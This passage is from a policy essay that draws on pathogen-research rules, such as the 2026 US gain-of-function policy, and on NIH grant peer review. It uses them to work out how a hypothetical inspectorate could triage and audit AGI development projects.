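Officials' estimates for a single building have varied just as widely. The US Department of Homeland Security planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study animal diseases such as foot-and-mouth, which spreads quickly among cattle and pigs. Klotz and Sylvester report that the department's first assessment implied about a 70% chance that the foot-and-mouth virus would escape and infect animals over the building's 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. That works out to 2.4% a year. The department later lowered the 50-year figure to 0.11%.

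A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had suspected that even the first estimate was too low. It blamed the second estimate on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates" and found that the department had incorrectly accounted for how one failure can make another more likely.

The two figures would justify very different precautions. The expected loss over 50 years is between $6 billion and $35 billion at 70%, and between $10 million and $55 million at 0.11%. Klotz and Sylvester trusted the committee and used 2.4% a year as a worst case for flu laboratories. At that rate, ten laboratories would have a 91% chance of at least one escape in ten years. This is a weak extrapolation, because the Kansas figure was for a different virus and an unbuilt facility.

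Human error is hard to predict from a building's plans, but it causes most accidents. In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), Klotz attributes 67% of potential exposures in one set of BSL-3 records, and 79.3% in another, to human error. A recent review, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cites a study of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021 in which procedural errors accounted for 69.3%. An inspector can watch for such errors without first deciding whose estimate of the overall risk is correct.

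### Sorting by organism

The oldest way to triage research, or sort it quickly into coarse groups, is by the organism it uses. Biologists place microbes in four risk groups. Microbes in group 1 do not make healthy adults ill, and those in group 2 cause diseases that are rarely serious and usually treatable. Microbes in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or fatal diseases, and there is usually no treatment or vaccine for those in group 4. A laboratory's biosafety level normally matches the risk group, but its safety committee can require more containment for a risky procedure, such as one that sprays droplets into the air.

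Reporting rules for accidents are stricter at higher biosafety levels. Under current rules, laboratories at levels 3 and 4 must report even a possible exposure to NIH immediately, while those at level 2 must do so only if the exposure is clear (NIH, 2026). A proposed replacement would cover many more kinds of biological research while "removing red tape for low-risk research", according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

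The US government also keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Laboratories must register before holding one, and the government screens their staff and inspects their buildings. Tier 1, the top tier, contains the agents that could do the most damage if someone deliberately misused them, such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Laboratories that hold these must also check that their staff are trustworthy.

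Lists of organisms are simple to use, but they can miss an experiment that makes a fairly harmless organism dangerous. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) instead proposed closer scrutiny for any pathogen that probably spreads well between people, causes severe disease, meets no existing immunity and differs genetically from anything in circulation.

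The White House moved partly in this direction in May 2024. One category of its new policy covered experiments that somebody might misuse and that involved listed pathogens and toxins. The other covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to produce a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential", such as one made more infectious or more deadly. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) reported that more studies would have to go through special reviews, though fewer than the government had first proposed. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who co-wrote the 2014 estimate, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance.

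| System | What leads to closer examination | Hazard or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk groups | How serious the disease is and whether doctors can treat it | Hazard |
| Biosafety levels | The organism and the planned procedure | Hazard, adjusted for the chance of exposure |
| Select agent list | A severe threat to health or farming | Mostly hazard |
| Tier 1 | Mass harm from deliberate misuse | Hazard, with a rough judgement of how likely misuse is |
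| 2024 policy | A dangerous organism and an experiment that could reasonably be expected to make it worse | Both |

None of these systems requires anyone to calculate a probability. Where likelihood matters, experts decide whether they would "reasonably" expect an outcome, which is much easier than deciding whether its probability is 0.2% or 0.0001%.

Most accidents can also happen outside the group ranked most hazardous. In the study of 309 incidents, group 3 pathogens were involved in 75% of the escapes from laboratories and group 4 pathogens in only 6.6%. But the world had only 38 BSL-4 laboratories in 2010 and 2011, compared with several thousand at BSL-3, so each BSL-4 laboratory may have had more escapes on average, or may have reported them more fully. The ranking depends on whether one compares individual laboratories or whole groups, as it does with leading developers and long shots.

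### The US policy of July 2026

The 2024 policy did not last long. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House approved the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20 this year. It drops the lists and applies to any biological agent that could harm people, animals, plants or the environment. Researchers have to consider whether their work could

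- make the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life;
- weaken immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- make the agent resist useful drugs or evade detection;
- make it more stable, or help it to spread;
- change which hosts or tissues it infects;
- make people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it;
- create or bring back an extinct or eradicated agent.

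Under the policy, research counts as "dangerous gain-of-function" if it is meant to produce one of these outcomes, does produce one or has a substantial risk of doing so, and if it could also have serious consequences for society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The federal government will no longer fund any of this research. If a study could only "potentially" produce one of the outcomes, agencies may fund it after an independent board confirms that it is not in the banned category. "Potentially" means that experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.

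The trigger therefore combines hazard and probability, with one exception. If a scientist is trying to make a virus more transmissible and success could do serious harm, the ban applies even if the experiment will probably fail.

Before applying for federal money, investigators must state in writing whether their research falls into either category. If it might, they must weigh its risks and benefits with their institution's review body, which must have at least five qualified members and no conflicts of interest. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the investigators and the review body write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The agency sends these to a single national board, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days.

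After a project is funded, the institution's review body looks at it at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous, the investigator must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding. The board may also randomly audit up to a quarter of investigators' statements that their work isn't covered. At the maximum rate, someone who made one false statement a year would have a 76% chance of facing an audit within five years.

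Most of this system does not seem to exist yet. The board was due within 90 days and the agencies' detailed guidance within 120. Counting from the policy's release on July 28, those deadlines fell in late October and late November, but no announcement of either seems to have appeared by early December. (The policy's introduction separately gives departments 180 days for their guidance, which would allow them until January.)

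The delay affects scientists whose work NIH has already stopped, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until both the guidance and the board exist.

### Tuberculosis and vague wording

NIH paused 40 projects in 2025 under the president's order, and about half of them involved tuberculosis, according to a Science report that Huxiu published in Chinese. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause the sudden kind of pandemic that the rules are meant to prevent. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves.

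Several experts had warned of something like this when the order came out in May 2025. They said its wording was vague enough to stop low-risk studies with large benefits, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted. The new policy has a similar problem. An experiment that makes tuberculosis bacteria resist a drug fits the third outcome on the list, so the rules apply unless reviewers decide that it couldn't have serious consequences for society, and reviewers could easily disagree about that.

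Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for years, thinks the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Science that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology worries that harsh penalties will drive scientists away from useful work. He told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

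The government responds that the old rules were worse. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says that a single clear standard now replaces several complex and subjective policies. It adds that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products and that an independent board will judge the risky cases impartially. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work.

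The case for an independent board is good, because an agency that wants a project to go ahead is a poor judge of its dangers. The claim of clarity is harder to accept while the guidance is missing. But critics cannot yet blame the new board for the tuberculosis cases, because NIH paused those projects a year earlier under a different procedure, and the board may release many of them.

### What an AGI inspectorate could copy

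Sorting by hazard would suit long shots because their odds are so uncertain, but inspectors could not simply copy the American wording, which would not help them choose among long shots. Every AGI project seeks AGI, so a rule based on what a project "seeks" would include all 225 projects in the illustrative portfolio. A rule that covered only a "substantial risk" of success would probably exclude all 200 long shots.

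A more useful list would start with warning signs that inspectors can already look for, such as plans to publish a model or to build self-improving AI. It could add others, such as letting an AI use outside computers without supervision. Founders could screen their own projects for these signs, as biologists screen their own research.

Inspectors could also assign projects to levels with increasing duties, as biosafety rules do for labs. A project unlikely to succeed might have to report only serious events, such as the theft of a model, while a leading developer would also report near misses. A project would move up a level when its work changed, just as a biologist must stop and report an experiment that proves more dangerous than expected.

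Self-reporting takes inspectors little time, but the answers need checking. Suppose ten of the 200 long shots have a dangerous feature, and the founders of seven admit it. If inspectors audit a quarter of the other 193, they will visit about 48 projects and find, on average, fewer than one of the three whose founders lied. At a day each, these audits would take about as long as two-hour checks of all 200 projects. They would be worth the time mainly if fear of an audit made more founders answer honestly, which requires a penalty that founders take seriously.

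The tuberculosis cases show why it would be better to test the questions on a few projects and have reviewers ready before questioning the rest. If a vague question led 40 long-shot projects to declare themselves dangerous, reviewing each for five days would take 200 of the inspectorate's 1,000 days. If the inspectorate also made them stop work until it had hired reviewers, harmless projects could wait for a year or more, and other founders would learn not to declare theirs.

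### What biosecurity has and AGI lacks

Even under rules that no longer depend on lists, biologists mostly judge changes to organisms they already know. They can look up how deadly H5N1 has been in people and whether a drug works against it. Nobody has built an AGI, so inspectors would have to judge a project's dangers from less capable systems, which may behave differently.

AGI has no accident record. The dispute over bird flu research started from a record of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, and the risk estimates still differed by a factor of thousands. An inspectorate with 225 projects would need about nine years to collect as many project-years of data, and by then many of the projects would be using different methods.

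Pathogen research also happens in places that governments can find. A laboratory must register to keep the anthrax bacterium legally, and it needs special rooms and equipment. An AGI project can rent computers in another country, and if Steven Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, it may need only one gaming GPU. Biosecurity rules are also weaker for research that needs only computers. The U.S. government's new policy generally does not prohibit such research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, and it only sets up a group to monitor how AI is changing biology.

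The power that comes with paying for research may be the hardest thing to copy. A university that loses its federal life-science grants for five years could lose whole departments, so it has good reason to supervise its scientists. The same threat would mean very little to a start-up with a billion dollars from investors. The White House acknowledges the same gap in biology, where extending the ban to everybody would take new legislation. For now, the only risk to institutions without federal funding is that ignoring the rules might count against them if they later apply for it.

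Grants would give overseers some influence over university AGI projects, which could also use their universities' review boards. A five-person start-up would have to appoint its entire staff to fill a five-member board like the ones biologists now need. For private companies, the nearest equivalent to a research grant is probably access to large amounts of computing power. A government could require projects to register before renting it, though this would not cover projects that own their machines.

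## How grant review sorts proposals it cannot reliably rank

Research funders sort proposals by how likely they are to produce something valuable, whereas rules on dangerous pathogens mostly sort research by the harm it could do. Funders have done this for long enough that others can check the results. Reviewers are fairly good at recognising weak proposals but poor at ranking the good ones. AGI inspectors would probably have the same difficulty if they tried to rank 200 projects that are each unlikely to succeed. But a funder that overlooks a good project can usually support another, while inspectors who miss a dangerous project cannot make up for it by visiting a safe one.

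### How NIH sorts 35,000 applications

NIH, the main US funder of medical research, had more than 35,000 grant applications under review in September. *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (NIH, 2026) describes its usual procedure. At least three members of an expert panel each read an application and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discusses roughly the half of applications with the best average scores and sets the rest aside.

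After the discussion, every panel member, not just the assigned reviewers, scores the application, and NIH averages the scores. It often converts the average into a percentile (lower is better), which shows how the application compares with others the same panel reviewed. Staff at one of NIH's institutes then weigh the reviews against the institute's priorities and propose a funding plan. The institute's director makes the final decision, according to NIH (2026).

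A government shutdown in late 2025 left a backlog, so NIH (2025) told most panels to discuss only the top third of applications. The middle third is labelled "competitive but not discussed", and staff can still fund those applications. NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026) explains that the category exists because strong applications might fall below such a strict cut-off. NIH meant this as an emergency measure, but it is keeping the rule for the January 2027 round because of record numbers of applications (*Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, 2026). With 35,000 applications, panels discuss 5,000 to 7,000 fewer than they normally would.

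NIH has also reduced the importance of exact scores. About half of its institutes used to have a "payline", a cut-off score for funding, according to FASEB, a federation of biological research societies. NIH has not allowed paylines since January 2026.

### How far reviewers agree

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who read an application than on the research it proposed.

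Discussion made reviewers agree more with their own panel but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so a single panel could easily have mistaken its consensus for accuracy.

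These results are less damning than they look, because NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing good work with other good work. Reviewers agree much more when the proposals vary more in quality. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) reports a reliability of 0.82 to 0.85 among panels that scored every project proposal, but only 0.31 to 0.50 in another scheme, where panels scored the proposals left after the best and worst had been removed. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

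Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated how many funding decisions depend on this kind of disagreement. They repeatedly resampled the scores that Australian panels had given to 2,705 proposals, to simulate panels with slightly different members. In the simulations, 9% of the proposals always won funding, 29% sometimes did, and 61% never did. Of the 620 proposals that had actually won funding, 59% sometimes lost it in the simulations.

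Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ even more, because members of one panel hear the same discussion. When two Australian panels judged the same 60 applications, they agreed on 83% of them, but most of those shared decisions were rejections. Of the applications that at least one panel funded, the other panel rejected more than 40%.

Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined factors including reviewers' experience and expertise, and found that most had small effects on disagreement.

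### What the scores predict

Reviewers can disagree and still be right on average. Li and Agha (2015), annotated in *Does peer review choose the best science?*, studied 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar records, grants scored about ten percentile points worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The scores were especially informative about rare successes, as the same ten-point difference went with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%.

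*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, the percentile explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant about 54% of the time. Even among grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

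Both findings can be true because a real average difference can still be nearly useless for predicting a single case. In Fang and colleagues' data, grants scored ten percentile points better had about 96 more citations on average. But citations varied much more than that from grant to grant, with a standard deviation of 574 in Li and Agha's full sample. Fang and colleagues had also excluded the weaker grants, which are the easiest to tell from the strong ones.

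Reviewers can reject bad proposals, and they also have some ability to recognise excellent ones. Li and Agha found that scores were most strongly linked to results among the best-scored grants, and Fang and colleagues found that grants in the top two percentiles earned more citations than the rest. Between about the third and the 20th percentile, however, scores barely predict results.

Neither study could show what the rejected projects would have achieved. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a partial check. A US stimulus law let NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 grants that had missed its cut-off. Their citation impact per dollar was not detectably different from that of 458 grants that had met the cut-off.

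Ranking would add little if AGI experts could rank long shots only as well as Fang and colleagues found that NIH panels rank strong grants. Suppose one of the 200 long shots will succeed and inspectors can visit 20. They would have a 10% chance of visiting that project if they chose at random, and about a 13% chance if they chose the 20 with the highest scores (assuming the scores follow a bell curve). If the experts could instead reliably rule out the hopeless half, choosing 20 at random from the other 100 would give the inspectors a 20% chance.

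In August, NIH proposed reporting review results more coarsely because, it argues, the scores have "imperfect discriminative ability". Panels would still score applications, but staff and applicants would learn only whether an application was in the top quarter, in the second quarter or not discussed. Comments closed on October 13, and NIH does not seem to have announced a decision by early December.

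The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that scores can still separate an application near the top of the ranking from one near the bottom, even if they cannot separate two neighbours. The evidence partly supports both sides. Most differences in score within the top quarter hardly matter, but hiding them all would also hide which applications were in the top 2%.

The bands would also leave many choices to staff. In the post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the pseudonymous biomedical scientist DrugMonkey (2026) puts NIH's overall success rate at about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about 20%. At that rate, staff would have to turn down nearly half of the top quarter, even if they funded nothing else. They might choose well, since Li and Agha found that the few grants funded despite very poor scores did better than those scores would suggest. But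 coarse bands make it harder for outsiders to notice when staff choose badly, so an AGI inspectorate that used them should record why it chose one project over another in the same band.

### Unusual ideas and lone supporters

Many long shots have poor odds partly because their methods are unusual, and reviewers tend to give unusual work lower scores. Wang cites a 2016 experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators scored highly novel proposals lower. Wang also cites a 2018 review of 105 studies, in which Guthrie and colleagues concluded that the clearest documented effect of grant review is a bias against innovative work. NIH panels also appear to penalise established researchers who change direction when renewing a grant.

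Li and Agha's results are some evidence that panels don't fear bold ideas, because panels that did should have been worse at spotting the proposals that led to the most-cited papers. But their sample contained only funded grants, so it left out any bold ideas the panels had rejected.

This bias would lead an overseer to underestimate an unusual project's chance of success. Suppose a long shot in the illustrative portfolio has a 0.1% chance of building AGI, but the experts dislike its method and say 0.05%. On the 20-day curve, the project should get about six days of inspection, but the experts' estimate would give it none. The inspectorate would also be slower than a funder to discover its mistake, because a founder probably won't complain about escaping an inspection the way a scientist will about losing a grant.

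Some funders try to protect unusual ideas with a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used them since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. He compared two ways the conference could have accepted 10% more papers, either by choosing those with the best average scores or by choosing those with one unusually keen reviewer. The papers with the best average scores ended up 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations, while those with one keen reviewer did about as well as a random draw.

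This is a reason not to trust a lone enthusiast, at least when the aim is to choose work that others will cite. It is less clearly a reason for an inspectorate to ignore a lone expert who says a strange method might work. A golden ticket would have used up one of the conference's limited places, whereas letting each of five experts pick two long shots for a one-day visit would use only 1% of the inspectorate's year.

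### Drawing lots

*Research Funding*, a 2016 article by Fang and Casadevall, calls the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". It proposes a partial lottery, in which reviewers pick out the good proposals and a random draw decides which get funded. Graves and colleagues had suggested a similar scheme that would fund the best proposals, reject the worst, and draw lots for those in between.

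The hard part is deciding which proposals are too close to separate. Heyard and colleagues developed a method for the Swiss National Science Foundation that starts by splitting each score into parts:

score = overall average + quality of the proposal + reviewer's generosity + noise

A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality, and how uncertain that estimate is, after allowing for reviewers who mark harshly or generously. It then calculates an expected rank:

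expected rank = 1 + sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better

Suppose there are three proposals, A, B and C. B has a 40% chance of being better than A, and C has a 10% chance, so A's expected rank is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. If C has a 20% chance of being better than B, then B's expected rank is 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8, and C's is 2.7. A and B are nearly tied, although a simple list would put them first and second.

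The foundation then sets a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. Each proposal has a range that contains its true rank with 50% probability. The foundation funds a proposal if its whole range is better than the line and rejects it if the whole range is worse. If the range crosses the line, the proposal goes into the draw.

Heyard and colleagues tried this on fellowship applications from February 2020. The medical panel had money for seven of the 14 proposals it discussed. The method would have funded five, rejected five and chosen two of the remaining four by lottery. In three of the five panels, the gap at the funding line was wide enough that no lottery would have been needed. Heyard and colleagues admit that they chose a 50% range for political reasons, because lotteries are controversial and a wider range would have put more proposals into them.

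The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used a simpler method for its small grants since 2022. Reviewers check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the Academy then picks winners at random from the roughly 60% that pass. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%. But their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the gain came from a change in who applied.

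The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it needed more time to learn about long-term research outcomes. No results on research quality seem to have appeared since.

Inspectors could use the Swiss method to find the projects that experts cannot confidently place in either the middling group or the long shots. They would not always need to draw lots among these projects, because a half-length inspection can still find problems, whereas half a fellowship is of little use. Suppose ten borderline projects each carry as much expected harm as a middling project, and the inspectors have 170 days for them. They can spend 17 days on each, or draw five by lot and spend 34 days on each of those.

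| Set-up time at each project | Harm removed by visiting all ten | Harm removed by drawing five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.082 |
| 5 days | 0.090 | 0.077 |
| 10 days | 0.059 | 0.070 |

Sharing the inspection time is better than a draw unless set-up takes more than about eight days. A draw still has the advantages of any random inspection, such as testing the inspectors' assumptions. But while the British Academy's lottery attracted applicants, no company will volunteer for an inspection lottery, and some small teams might stop describing themselves as AGI projects to avoid it.

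### Milestones

A funder that cannot tell which project will work can also pay for one stage at a time. It funds the first experiments, agrees on a milestone and releases more money only to the projects that reach it.

ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy research, gives its programme directors a lot of freedom to choose projects without a panel. Wang describes a 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney, which found that the directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers or that reviewers called creative. The resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. This is encouraging for funders who want to support disputed ideas, but it is evidence about how the directors chose projects, not about whether milestones work. Strict milestones could even undo the benefit, since Wang notes that the clearest evidence of a funding rule producing more exceptional work comes from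 a scheme that tolerated failure for a long time.

Funders stop funding a project when it misses a milestone, but an inspectorate would have to start scrutinizing a project when it reaches one. A project that misses a milestone could still be dangerous, especially if Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like system could look useless for years before suddenly becoming powerful.

The benefits could still be large. Suppose that any project that builds AGI must first pass some milestone, such as a system that learns many unfamiliar tasks without help, and that 5% of the long shots reach it. That would be about ten of the 200, each of which would then have a 1% chance of success. On the 20-day curve, the best split would give each of these ten about 37 days, each leading developer 51 and each middling project 19. The 1,000 days would remove 1.13 units of expected harm instead of 0.81.

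If half of the successful long shots skipped the milestone or hid it, the figure would fall to 0.92, which is still an improvement. Inspectors would also need to learn of the milestone in time to act, so a law would have to require founders to report it.

### Misses and false alarms

A funder with 40 equally good proposals and money for 20 can pick at random and lose nothing, because any 20 will do. But an inspectorate that can visit only 20 of 40 equally suspicious projects, one of which is about to build AGI, will miss that project half the time, however fairly it chooses.

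Unlike a grant panel, an AGI inspectorate should keep track of the projects in its lowest group. NIH can set an application aside and forget it because the applicant will either reapply or do something else, but a long-shot AGI project carries on with its work after inspectors set it aside. It should still have to file the short annual report and remain subject to random visits, and the inspectors should reconsider it when it reaches a milestone.

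Reviewers of AGI projects should also weigh one another's opinions differently from grant reviewers. Wang cites research showing that negative information from one reviewer disproportionately affects a group's evaluation. A funder with more good proposals than money can reject any that worry a reviewer and still have good ones to fund. But if AGI reviewers behaved the same way, one sceptic who called a method hopeless could talk the others out of an inspection. An inspectorate should let any reviewer call for a closer look.

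Suppose three reviewers each have a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous long shot and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless one. If the inspectors visit a project only when at least two reviewers are worried, they will catch a dangerous project 78% of the time and make about six unnecessary visits among the 200. If one worried reviewer is enough, they will catch it 97% of the time and make about 54 unnecessary visits. At a day each, the 48 extra visits would take about a twentieth of the inspectorate's year.

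Real reviewers would probably be less accurate than this. They would probably also be less independent, since many would share the assumption that AGI needs a lot of compute. The inspectorate would do better to choose reviewers who disagree about how AGI might be built, even though they would agree less about individual projects.

Grant applicants and AGI founders also have opposite reasons to misrepresent their projects. The Australian researchers whom Graves and colleagues surveyed typically spent 22 working days on a proposal, trying to make their work look as promising as possible. A founder who wanted to avoid an inspection would try to make the project look hopeless. But the founder also has to persuade investors that the project will work, so inspectors could ask to see the documents the investors received.
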